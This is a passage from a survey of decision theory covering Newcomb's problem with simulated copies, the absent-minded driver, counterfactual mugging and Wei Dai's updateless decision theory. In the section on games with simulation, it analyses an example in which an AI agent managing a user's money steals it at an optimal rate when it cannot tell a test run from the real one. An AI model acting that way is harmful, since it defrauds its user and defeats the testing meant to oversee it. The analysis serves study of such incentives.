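Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is worse in the states where the agent is the copy. The agent's credence s that it is the copy can be far below 1/2, since one-boxing is better whenever 1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s), or s > 1/1001.

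The evidential rule also favours one-boxing, by a margin that Neal calculates as $999,000R, where R is again the predictor's accuracy. For R near 1 this is twice the causal margin, because the causal rule counts the effect of only one choice when two versions of the agent are choosing. If both take one box, the real person gains 2 × $499,500 = $999,000.

Nozick had supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would always advise taking both. In a 2006 paper, Neal answers that the friend may not exist, since the predictor may have simulated the agent but not the friend, and that a friend who understood the situation would advise one-boxing. The second part of this answer is doubtful, because a friend who knows he is looking at real money also knows that the person beside him is not a simulation.

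### Copies that are selfish or can tell what they are

If each version cares only about itself, the causal rule favours two-boxing again. The predictor will shut down the copy whatever the copy chooses, so the copy has nothing to gain. One-boxing then scores 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$500 compared with two-boxing.

Neal finds such selfishness bizarre, because the copy thinks almost exactly as the real person does and is never sure that it isn't the real person. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so anyone who cares nothing for a near-duplicate should care nothing for their future self. He may be right, but decision theories normally take an agent's preferences as given. If the argument works only for agents that care about their duplicates, selfish agents who follow the causal rule still end up poor. The argument also doesn't help with Yudkowsky and Soares's twins, since each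 twin wants money only for itself. An agent unsure which twin it is will still defect if it follows the causal rule, because defecting pays more for either twin.

The copy must also be unable to tell that it is a copy. If a sign on its wall said so, a causal agent's copy would take one box, while the real agent, seeing no sign, would take both and leave with $1,001,000. The prediction would be wrong, so a predictor has to hide the difference to predict causal agents correctly. Subtler clues matter too. If the agent starts at even odds and then notices something 1,000 times as likely for the real person as for the copy, its credence in being the copy falls to 1/1001, which is the break-even point, and any stronger evidence makes it two-box.

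### Predictors that study or prove

Neal accepts that the argument fails if the predictor only studies people, and he thinks the agent should then take both boxes. To support this he describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population. It fills everyone's box if most people one-box and leaves everyone's empty otherwise. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. A typical participant who starts out thinking these equally likely and then one-boxes should be 80% confident that the million is there, so the evidential rule favours one-boxing. But all participants find the same thing in the closed box, and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the usual objection that one-boxers end up richer does not apply.

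This position is harder to accept in the standard problem, where predictions differ from person to person. Two predictors could each be right 70% of the time, one by sorting people into categories and the other by running an almost perfect simulation but having a careless assistant who fills the box wrongly 30% of the time. With the simulating predictor, the copy's one-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 0.3 to 0.7, so the causal advantage of one-boxing is 0.5 × $400,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $199,500. The sorting predictor makes no copy, so the causal rule favours two-boxing. Yet with either predictor, one-boxers average $700,000 and two-boxers $301,000. Anyone who one-boxes because of those averages will see no reason to treat the predictors differently.

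If the agent is a program, the predictor may be able to prove what it will output. The prediction is then certain to be right, but the predictor has run no copy of the agent, so there is no simulation the agent might be in. Neal claims that predicting human beings almost perfectly requires simulating them, but he sets digital agents aside as a different problem. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might treat anything certain to match its choice as an exact copy, even if it is not a simulation, which would restore the case for one-boxing. But it is hard to see what it means for an agent to be a proof about itself, unless it means that the agent's decision determines the proof's conclusion. In that case, the argument no longer requires the agent to be uncertain about where it is.

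People may also find one-boxing attractive for reasons unrelated to simulation. Drescher imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money. The opaque box is full whenever the player takes it alone and empty whenever they take both, however cleverly they try to surprise the predictor. After a hundred rounds, the player may well one-box for real money because of that record, without ever wondering whether they are a simulated copy.

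### Counting copies

The credence of 1/2 assumes one copy and one real person. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor with 75% accuracy that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent one-boxes. In advance, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

An agent in this problem faces the boxes once on heads and twice on tails. This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to erase her memory between awakenings. "Halfers" say that on waking she should have credence 1/2 in heads, while "thirders" say 1/3, because only a third of the expected awakenings follow heads. So a halfer facing the boxes has credence 1/4 in being the copy, and a thirder has credence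 1/3. Both one-box, which has a causal advantage of $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder.

Thirders and halfers can disagree if the predictor is weaker. Suppose it simulates the agent with probability c and otherwise fills the box at random, so its accuracy is (1 + c)/2. One-boxing is the better policy in advance if c is above 0.001, which corresponds to an accuracy above 0.5005. The evidential rule gives the same threshold. A thirder's credence in being the copy is c/(1 + c), so the causal rule also gives exactly this threshold. A halfer's credence is c/2, so a halfer who uses the causal rule one-boxes only if c is above about 0.002.

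The general form of the thirder's rule is called generalised thirding or the self-indication assumption. Among the situations that the agent can't tell apart,

P(being in situation s) = expected number of times the agent is in s ÷ expected number of times it is in any of the situations.

Copy-counting probabilities of this kind are easy to misuse. Counterfactual mugging is a puzzle about paying a predictor after losing a coin toss. In one variant, the predictor asks the agent for $101 on heads. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads, which it determines by running two copies of the agent that see heads. An agent that hears the request should have credence 2/3 in being a copy. If it credits each copy with earning the full $100, it calculates the expected value of paying as 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33. But a policy of paying loses an average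 of $0.50 a round, since 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $101 = −$0.50.

The mistake depends on how the predictor uses the copies. If it picks one at random and follows its choice, each copy's payment adds only $50 on average. The correct score is then 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, or about −$0.33, so the agent refuses. If the predictor requires both copies to pay, a copy that expects the other to pay does cause a gain of $100, and the score of $33 is correct. The agent will therefore keep doing whatever it expects to do, and the causal rule gives a payer no reason to change, although refusing is the better policy.

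### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard model of one choice made at several places. A driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

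If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Suppose he has adopted this plan and reaches an exit. He is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so by copy-counting his credence in being at the first is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Under the causal rule, he holds his behaviour at the other exit fixed, so continuing is worth 2 at the first exit (a 2/3 chance of 1 and a 1/3 chance of 4) and 1 at the second.

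- Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6
- Leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

The options tie, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. If he kept the credence of 3/5 but assumed that changing p now would also change p at the other exit, he would prefer p = 1/3, a policy worth only 1. That reasoning counts his influence twice, once in the credence and again in the effect of his choice.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) therefore pairs the evidential rule with generalised double halving, a different way of assigning credences. This method gives each complete history its ordinary probability, then divides that probability equally among the places in the history where the agent might be.

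### Optimal policies and stable policies

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) models an agent that sees an observation, acts, moves to a new state and remembers nothing. The model covers the absent-minded driver, both versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, as long as any predictor works by running a copy of the agent. Taylor proves that in this model, every policy that is best in advance satisfies the causal rule with copy-counting probabilities.

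The proof uses a small change in policy that shifts probability from act b to act a after some observation. The resulting change in expected utility is the expected number of visits to each place where the agent might see that observation, times the advantage of a over b there, summed over all such places. Apart from a constant factor, this is the causal comparison of a with b under copy-counting. A policy that sometimes chooses b when a scores higher therefore cannot be the best, because a small shift towards a would improve it.

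The converse is false. If the driver's payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, he should always continue. But if he expects always to leave, he will leave, because he is sure he is at the first exit and thinks that continuing would only take him to the second, where he would leave and get 0. The causal rule can show that no small change would improve a policy, but an agent following it can't coordinate a change at several places at once. Taylor's post also leaves open how to extend the result to an agent that can simulate its predictor.

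The same trap exists in Newcomb's problem. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority, where every version of the agent one-boxes with probability p. The agent has credence 3/4 in being a simulation, and a simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree. The causal advantage of one-boxing is

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This is zero at p ≈ 0.99983, which is also the best policy to choose in advance and earns eight cents more than one-boxing with certainty. But at p = 0 it is −$250. An agent that expects all its copies to two-box sees no chance of changing the majority, so it two-boxes and gets $1,000.

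Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to agents that are similar but not identical. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each cooperate or defect, and Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time. Each time, Theodora's behaviour matches a process that runs three simulations of Dorothea and follows the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea has credence 6/7 that she is simulated. Three policies satisfy the causal rule: always defecting, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. The last is the best policy available, and the one at 0.36 is the worst.

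They find that some version of this method works whenever the other party's behaviour varies continuously with the agent's probabilities. When that behaviour jumps suddenly, in some cases no reasonable account of where the agent might be makes the causal rule agree with the best policy. Nozick's original predictor has such a jump, because it leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random. However many simulated choices the predictor samples, an agent could one-box with a probability so close to 1 that the samples would almost certainly all be one-boxing, as they would be for an agent that always one-boxes.

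The gap between stable and optimal policies also matters for computation. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), deciding whether any policy reaches a target value, or whether all fall short by a fixed margin, is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that a policy satisfying the causal condition always exists. These policies are the points that meet the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, so they are a more practical target for an algorithm. But the policy an algorithm finds this way may not be optimal. For example, it may be the one where the driver always leaves at the first exit.

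### Games in which players simulate one another

Recent work applies the same ideas to agents that can be copied. In an example from *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025), an AI agent manages a user's money and can invest it or steal it. The user first runs the agent once in simulation, and the agent can't tell whether it is being simulated. The example's results fit utilities of 1 for investing, 3 for stealing successfully and 0 for being caught in the simulation. If the agent steals with probability p, its expected utility is (1 − p)(1 + 2p). This is highest, at 9/8, when p = 1/4, so a single test reduces theft but does not prevent it.

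The paper shows that the agent's problem is equivalent to one with two players who are randomly assigned the simulated and real roles and must follow the same policy. Without that requirement, one would agree to always invest and the other to always steal. Half the time the investor would be in the simulation and the thief in the real world, for an average of 3/2. An agent and its copy can't make this arrangement because neither can tell which of them should invest and which should steal.

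Simulation can also help the simulated player by giving others a reason to trust that player. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In one of them, Alice decides whether to trust Bob, who then chooses between two games. One is a guessing game that costs Alice 150 unless she guesses Bob's number. The other is a joint project worth 100 to each, in which Alice can try to steal Bob's profits by guessing his password. Simulating Bob would protect Alice in the guessing game but also let her rob him in the project. Both players do best if simulation is neither cheap nor prohibitively expensive.

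Those results assume that a simulation reveals what the other player will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers players whose random choices nobody can foresee, so that simulating them reveals only the probability of each choice. This sometimes leads to better outcomes than full prediction and sometimes to worse ones. This kind of simulation can increase cooperation when the simulating player can trust the other partially, or when the players need to coordinate as well as trust each other. It doesn't help if the simulated player sees the other's move before choosing.

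## Counterfactual mugging and whether to pay, from 2009

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov posed a case in which an agent has to pay for a benefit that it knows it will never receive. This differs from Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem with open boxes, where the agent has already received the benefit.

### The offer

A predictor tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent knows that the predictor is honest and doesn't make mistakes. The agent's choice now affects only whether it loses the $100.

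Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

A policy of refusing is worth $0, because an agent who refuses pays nothing on tails and receives nothing on heads. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is certain to leave the agent $100 worse off than refusing.

Nesov ruled out some easy reasons to pay. The predictor will never come back, so the agent can't profit from a reputation for paying. The coin is deterministic, so an agent who believes that quantum events split the world into branches can't justify paying for the sake of counterparts who saw heads, since almost none did. The agent also couldn't commit to paying in advance, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. If it had known earlier, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused, which would have made paying cheaper than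 refusing.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a similar case in 2007, before Nesov's post, and credited it to Joshua Von Korff, a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Every day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. The traveller can give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin only if the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar that day. Von Korff had proposed that people should plan all their future decisions to maximise expected utility as they now see it, and stick to the plan. A traveller who does this gives the beggar a penny.

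Easwaran found this very odd. Von Korff answered that if people could get food in no other way, everyone would see generous people doing well, and generosity would spread. That is true, but only because the meetings are repeated. A generous traveller who meets a beggar today will meet gods on other days and collect their gold. Nesov's agent has no later chance to gain, because it faces only one toss and has already lost it.

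### What is new compared with Newcomb's problem

A one-boxer with closed boxes expects to find the million, and a hitchhiker who pays is alive to do so, but someone who pays Nesov's predictor knows they will get nothing in return. The causal and evidential rules both favour refusing. Paying only causes the agent to lose $100, and because the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, paying is evidence only of that loss.

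The hitchhiker's case also differs from counterfactual mugging in whether refusing to pay is consistent with what the agent knows. If the driver never makes mistakes, a traveller who would refuse never reaches town, so refusing once in town would contradict what the traveller knows. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks everyone who gets tails, so an agent can refuse and keep the $100 without contradicting anything he knows.

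Both sides can therefore ask "why ain'cha rich?" Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each face one toss, and half of each group get tails. The payers gain 500 × $10,000 − 500 × $100 = $4,950,000 in total, and the refusers gain nothing. Yet among the people who got tails, every refuser is $100 richer than every payer. So comparing winnings can't settle the dispute until we decide whether to count the people who got heads.

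The simulation argument also applies here if the predictor, on heads, runs a copy of the agent and tells it that the coin landed tails. An unselfish agent with credence 1/2 in being that copy then has a causal reason to pay. The puzzle is hardest for an agent that knows it is not a simulation, perhaps because the predictor used a proof instead.

### The case for paying

One commenter on Nesov's post suggested imagining that the predictor is about to say instead that it would have handed over $10,000, but it worked out that the agent would have refused to pay on tails. Anyone who heard this would wish they had been the sort of person who pays. An agent that doesn't yet know which message is coming has good reason to want to be that sort of person, which requires paying when asked. If the predictor makes no mistakes, an agent can't receive the $10,000 on heads and also keep its $100 on tails.

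Another commenter offered a more everyday version. Two tickets are left in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, at $100 each, and one of them must win. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and most people would probably feel they owe him the money. But this feeling may come from details that are absent from Nesov's version. You will see Bob again, and you want him to do you similar favours. Bob might also have given you the prize without asking himself whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket.

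*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob understands how Alice thinks, but he is in another room and can't read her face. He states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she would show a low card, he can conclude that a hidden card is high.

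- Show a low card, hide a high one: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 lost on average
- Hide both: p is always 1/2, so she loses $0.25 each time

So hiding the card whether it is high or low is the better policy, although Alice could save 25 cents by showing a low card once she has seen it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. People follow the same policy when they decline to answer an innocent question so that their silence on another occasion will give nothing away. But they may actually face that other occasion, whereas Alice plays only once.

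According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an agent has to depart from the standard theory in two ways to act as it would have committed itself to act. It has to choose a whole decision rule instead of a single act, and it has to stop conditioning on what it has observed. Choosing a rule isn't enough in counterfactual mugging, because an agent that scores policies after taking the tails result into account values "pay on tails" at −$100 and "refuse on tails" at $0, so it refuses. Meacham's cohesive decision theory and the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed later in 2009 make both changes, and both can recommend paying.

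An agent can follow such a theory and still believe, and bet, that the coin landed tails. It only leaves that belief out when it scores policies to choose one.

### The case for refusing

People who refuse to pay accept that they would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but say this doesn't matter because it landed tails. The expected value of $4,950 gives half the weight to an outcome that the agent knows didn't happen, so citing it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already have a reason to care about that outcome.

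Payers can reply that the refuser's calculation also rests on an assumption, because it gives weight only to tails. They can add that people mostly think about decision theory before they face the decisions, when a rule of paying is clearly the better one to have. This argument is convincing for future tosses, but much less so for a toss that happened before the agent had thought about the matter, which is the case Nesov described.

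Parfit's objection to Gauthier, that a useful disposition can produce irrational acts, also seems stronger here than in the hitchhiker case, where the disposition got the hitchhiker out of the desert. A payer who sees tails has a disposition that was a good gamble but lost. The agent may still be glad, in general, to be the kind of person who pays, but that is a reason to have been a payer before the toss. It takes a further argument to show that it is also a reason to hand over the money now.

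Higher stakes make this easier to feel. Suppose the predictor asks for the agent's hand, and would have saved the agent's life if the coin had landed heads. Many people would want to commit to this in advance, but far fewer would give up the hand once the coin had landed tails. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined a predictor that asks the agent to murder 15 people. One replied that an agent in that position is more likely to have gone insane than to have met such a predictor. That may be good practical advice, but it avoids the question by changing what the agent believes.

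With Nesov's stakes, an agent unsure which view is right might pay as a hedge. If paying is worth $4,950 on one view and −$100 on the other, and the agent has credence c in the first, paying is better when 4,950c > 100(1 − c), or when c is above about 0.02. This calculation assumes that a dollar gives comparably strong reasons on both views, and it doesn't help settle which view is correct.

### A recent defence of updating

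Anthony DiGiovanni defends refusing to pay in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (March 2024). EDT is evidential decision theory, and anthropic updating means revising beliefs on evidence about one's own place in the world, as thirders do in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The main objection he considers is that combining the two guarantees a loss, which he illustrates with two bets adapted from a 2010 paper by Briggs.

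Suppose Beauty is offered a bet before she goes to sleep that pays $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she is offered a second bet that loses $19 on heads and pays $6 on tails. Before she sleeps, the first bet has an expected value of $1.50. On waking, a thirder has credence 2/3 in tails, and the evidential rule counts the $6 twice because she will make the same choice at both awakenings. Under this rule, the second bet is worth 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67. So she accepts every bet and loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

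DiGiovanni replies that an agent chooses only among the acts available to it. If Beauty can commit before the experiment, she will commit to taking the first bet and refusing the second. If she can't, the second bet is a good one given her beliefs when she wakes, and losing money on the two bets together doesn't show that taking it is a mistake. He compares this to the claim that an agent should commit to paying the counterfactual mugger if it gets the chance, but should refuse to pay if it is "born into" the problem. He sees no reason to keep giving half the weight to the world in which the coin landed the other way, because that world "simply doesn't exist".

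This position is consistent, because the agent has different options before and after the toss. DiGiovanni also admits that he can't refute someone who accepts as a basic principle that decisions should be best according to some prior. He argues mainly against people who think the certain loss proves the principle.

A commenter objected that agents able to modify themselves will usually choose to stop updating, so nearly all later agents will descend from ones that did. The commenter thought it would be strange if updating were correct and almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni answered that those later agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, and nobody has bound him. The commenter then pointed out that a person who decides to stop updating must choose a starting date for that policy. An agent that resolves today to honour its present prior could equally reason that its 15-year-old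 self would have made the same resolution if it had known how, and act as though it had. DiGiovanni replied that failing to do this is a mistake only from a hypothetical predecessor's point of view, which isn't his own.

His answer supports refusing to pay, but only in limited cases. An agent that updates will try to make itself pay on every toss it can foresee. After that, it differs from a committed payer only on tosses that had already happened when it made the change.

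### A predictor that rewards refusers

Another comment on Nesov's post introduced a rival predictor called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused the original request and nothing to agents that would have paid. No-mega asks no questions and offers no choices, so being disposed to pay can only hurt an agent that meets it.

Suppose an agent will meet the rival with probability p and the original predictor with probability 1 − p. A later commenter worked out the result with the payment set at 1 and each reward at 10.

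- Pay: (1 − p) × 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5(1 − p)
- Refuse: 10p

Paying is better if 4.5 > 14.5p, which means p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. With Nesov's stakes, the condition is 4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p, and the threshold rises to 0.33.

Nesov replied that a payer has to give money only in the exact situation he described, not to anyone who asks. Another reader argued that once the original predictor has appeared, the agent knows that it exists and still has no reason to expect the rival. But that reply uses evidence the payer was supposed to ignore. If the agent may consider which predictor it has met, it needs a reason not to consider how the coin landed as well.

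An agent could answer this objection in two ways. It could ignore everything it has observed and rely on its prior over all possible predictors. Since someone can always invent a third predictor that punishes the agents the rival rewards, the unknown predictors may roughly cancel out, leaving the one the agent has a specific reason to take seriously. Or it could stipulate that the problem contains only one predictor, which makes the calculation easy but assumes what the objection questions. Like Newcomb's Revenge, the rival predictor limits the claim that a disposition is profitable, but it doesn't support the refuser's own reason, which would be just as good if the rival were impossible.

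Even with one predictor, the payer needs to know which probabilities to use. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (July 2009), a LessWrong writer called MBlume replaces the coin with a marble in an urn. The predictor gives 1,000 units of utility to payers if the marble is red and asks for 1,000 if it is blue. Since the amounts are equal, paying is the better policy only if the probability of red is above one half. But the agent has spent years studying the marble and its credence has gone up and down, and a prediction market has tracked the evidence as well. A fair coin hides the difficulty, because everyone's credence was one half until it landed. With the marble, one agent might pay and another refuse only because they rewind to different dates. (The problem is worse if the predictor uses a digit of pi, where even the agent's own calculations count as evidence.)

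### When refusing loses on both sides of the coin

Two LessWrong writers, Chris Leong and cousin_it, independently thought of a symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. The predictor tosses a coin, tells the agent the result and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

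| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

Whichever way the coin lands, the agent saves $100 by refusing if it treats what it would do on the other side as fixed. An agent that reasons this way refuses on both sides and gets nothing, while one that pays on both gets $9,900 for certain. The refuser can't object that the benefit goes to someone who doesn't exist, because if the coin lands heads, what the agent would have done on tails determines how much real money it receives.

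Leong's *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* changes the price to $1 and replaces the reward with a threat. The predictor does $1 million of damage to an agent if it predicts that the agent would have refused to pay had the coin landed the other way. It seals its prediction in an envelope before speaking to the agent, and opens the envelope after the agent has chosen. One commenter was untroubled, reasoning that any punishment for refusing on heads would happen only in a tails world that doesn't exist. Another replied that the predictor had presumably foreseen that the commenter would reason the same way on tails, and would therefore punish the commenter on heads. Someone else noted that paying in response to threats may encourage them. Leong dealt with this by stipulating that nobody will ever find out and that the predictor will never do it again.

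Leong intends the case as an argument against the idea that agents should stop caring about possible worlds that an observation has ruled out. He quotes Garrabrant, who thinks that the standard arguments for maximising expected utility all depend on this idea and that expected utility theory is therefore mistaken.

A defender of updating has a good reply. The agent on heads and the agent it would have been on tails reason in nearly the same way, like Yudkowsky and Soares's twins. If the agent treats its twin's choice as varying with its own, it should expect that if it pays on heads, it would also have paid on tails, and so will receive $10,000. It can pay entirely for its own benefit, knowing how the coin landed and caring nothing for the other world. The case therefore counts against agents that treat their behaviour on the two sides as unrelated, but it gives no direct reason to pay Nesov's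 predictor.

The reply is less secure if the predictor asks for different amounts, such as $100 on heads and $200 on tails, because the agent can't be as sure that it would decide the same way in both cases. Paying in both still guarantees at least $9,800, which an agent will see if it compares whole policies but might miss if it judges each case separately.

### Who gains from the policy

Demski draws the general distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In "all-upside" cases, an agent that decides as its earlier self would have wished does better in the situation it is actually in. In "mixed-upside" cases, the gain goes to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes to be real. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, and the symmetric version is all-upside.

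The two cases also differ in how much the prior matters. In the symmetric case, paying on both sides earns $9,900 however biased the coin is. In Nesov's case, if the coin lands heads with probability q, a policy of paying is worth 10,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars on average, which is positive only if q is above 1/101. If the coin lands heads once in 200 tosses, for example, committing to pay loses money on average. Two agents with different priors can therefore agree about the symmetric case and disagree about Nesov's.

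A commenter on Demski's post suggested that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. On this view, the difference is whether the agent would still be in its present situation if it chose otherwise. An agent who refuses to pay still meets the mugger, but a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay doesn't reach town. This makes the hitchhiker's case all-upside only if the driver is never wrong. If she sometimes mistakenly rescues someone who won't pay, a hitchhiker can reach town and still refuse, so his situation begins to look like counterfactual mugging.

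The distinction affects what counts as a fair test of a theory. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* proposes that theories that don't update should do well whenever the payoff depends on what the agent would do after any observation, while theories that do update should be judged only on cases where the payoff depends on what the agent does after the observation it actually makes. By that standard, a theory that updates is not at fault for losing money on average to Nesov's predictor. But the standard assumes that such a theory can ignore the other observations, and people who favor paying reject that assumption.

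Demski thinks an agent may need separate mechanisms for the two kinds of case, because all-upside cases allow firm guarantees and mixed-upside cases involve compromise. Another commenter objected that this position is unstable. Before the coin toss, ordinary expected utility favors becoming an agent that pays, so an agent that can rewrite itself won't remain one that refuses for long.

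## Updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2010

A designer can write a program that pays the mugger from the start, rather than wait for an agent to rewrite itself to do so. In August 2009, the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai described such a program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai combined ideas from the forum's discussions with some new ones, partly because Yudkowsky had not yet published his own theory, timeless decision theory. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* lists a 2006 email that Dai later called an early version of the idea. The name "updateless decision theory" came after the 2009 post.

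### The algorithm

The agent is a program S with access to its own source code. Its input X is a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and its output Y is its decision. Dai asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other output Z. The designer can't find out by running S, because they are still working out what S should be.

Some of the consequences are computational. A program that calls S as a subroutine with input X receives Y and continues from there. If a program represents Yudkowsky and Soares's twins by calling S once for each twin, with the same input, then either both twins cooperate or both defect.

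Logical consequences also include effects on programs that never call S. A program might instead call S′, which has different code but always gives the same output as S. Choosing the output of S then also determines the output of S′. This dependence can be partial, for example if S′ matches S on only some inputs or returns only the first bit of S's output.

Dai treats the physical universe as another program, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program the universe is, so its designer gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. The designer also gives it a utility function over the ways these programs might run from start to finish, which Dai calls their execution histories.

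1. It receives the input X.
2. For each possible output Y, it estimates how all the programs on the list would run if S returned Y on input X. This gives a probability for each combination of histories.
3. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that combination and adds up the results.
4. It returns the output with the highest total.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), writes the total as

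EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E ranges over the combinations of histories, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the program returns Y on X. Dai calls the part of the agent that supplies these probabilities its "mathematical intuition". If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, its utility function reduces to a weighted sum over the programs, and the fixed weights act as the agent's prior.

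### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, with the sides of Nesov's coin swapped, so the predictor asks for the $100 on heads. In slightly simplified form, the world program is:

```
P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is heads, and S("heads") is "pay":
        subtract 100 from balance
    if coin is tails, and Predict(S, "heads") is "pay":
        add 10,000 to balance
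```

The agent starts with $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and takes the money if S returns "pay". On tails, the program requests nothing from the agent and calls the predictor, which computes what S would return on the input "heads". The program then adds $10,000 if the predicted output is "pay".

The agent gives a weight of one half to each run of the program. Suppose it receives the input "heads" and the predictor is perfect.

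- Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

Paying is better by $4,950, the same margin as before the toss. If the predictor makes mistakes, the agent has to examine the prediction routine to estimate how closely it follows S. Paying is still better if returning "pay" raises the probability of the prediction "pay" by more than 0.01.

The algorithm gives the same answer whether the predictor runs S itself, runs an equivalent program or proves a theorem about S. So the agent pays even if it is certain it isn't a simulation, unlike an agent that pays only because it might be the predictor's copy.

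### Why there is no updating step

An agent that updates on receiving "heads" would give the tails run a weight of zero and refuse to pay. Dai's algorithm doesn't update, and in most problems it doesn't need to. Suppose a world program never calls S with input X, and nothing in it depends logically on what S returns for X. If utilities are added across worlds, that program contributes the same amount to the total for every output. Removing it and rescaling the remaining weights therefore can't change which output ranks highest.

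The two procedures can therefore disagree only when a world that the observation rules out still depends on what the agent does after that observation. This happens in counterfactual mugging, where the balance after tails depends on the output for "heads".

Dai's second example shows how updateless decision theory reproduces ordinary Bayesian behaviour. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability p that the ball will be red. It scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white. The world program takes a number that encodes the order of the balls, and it calls S before each draw with the list of colours drawn so far.

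Suppose the list contains one red ball. S receives this input only in the orders that begin with red, so its answer affects the score only in those orders. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of them. The average score for the second draw is then (4/9) log₂ p + (5/9) log₂(1 − p), which is highest at p = 4/9. A Bayesian who had updated on the first ball would give the same answer. In general, the best answer is the number of red balls left divided by the total number of balls left. Dai adds that the agent could also approximate it by generating many random functions from lists of colours to probabilities and keeping the one with the best average score.

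LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* describes Dai's first version as the evidential rule with the observations left out, which it says is meant to avoid dynamic inconsistency. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it makes when the time comes. An AI system with this fault has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. The LessWrong writer cousin_it describes the theory more informally in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010): "You're all your copies at once."

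### Transparent boxes

The same method works for Newcomb's problem with open boxes. Under the full-box rule, the world program first computes what S returns on the input "full", which means that the million is visible. If S returns "one-box", the program fills the box and calls S with "full". Otherwise it leaves the box empty and calls S with "empty".

Suppose S receives "full" and the predictor is perfect. If S returns "one-box", the program pays $1,000,000. If it returns "two-box", the predictor will have left the box empty, so the program pays at most $1,000. No run of the program pays $1,001,000, although an agent that updates on seeing the full box expects to get that amount by taking both boxes. Dai's agent therefore takes only one box, even when it sees that the box is full.

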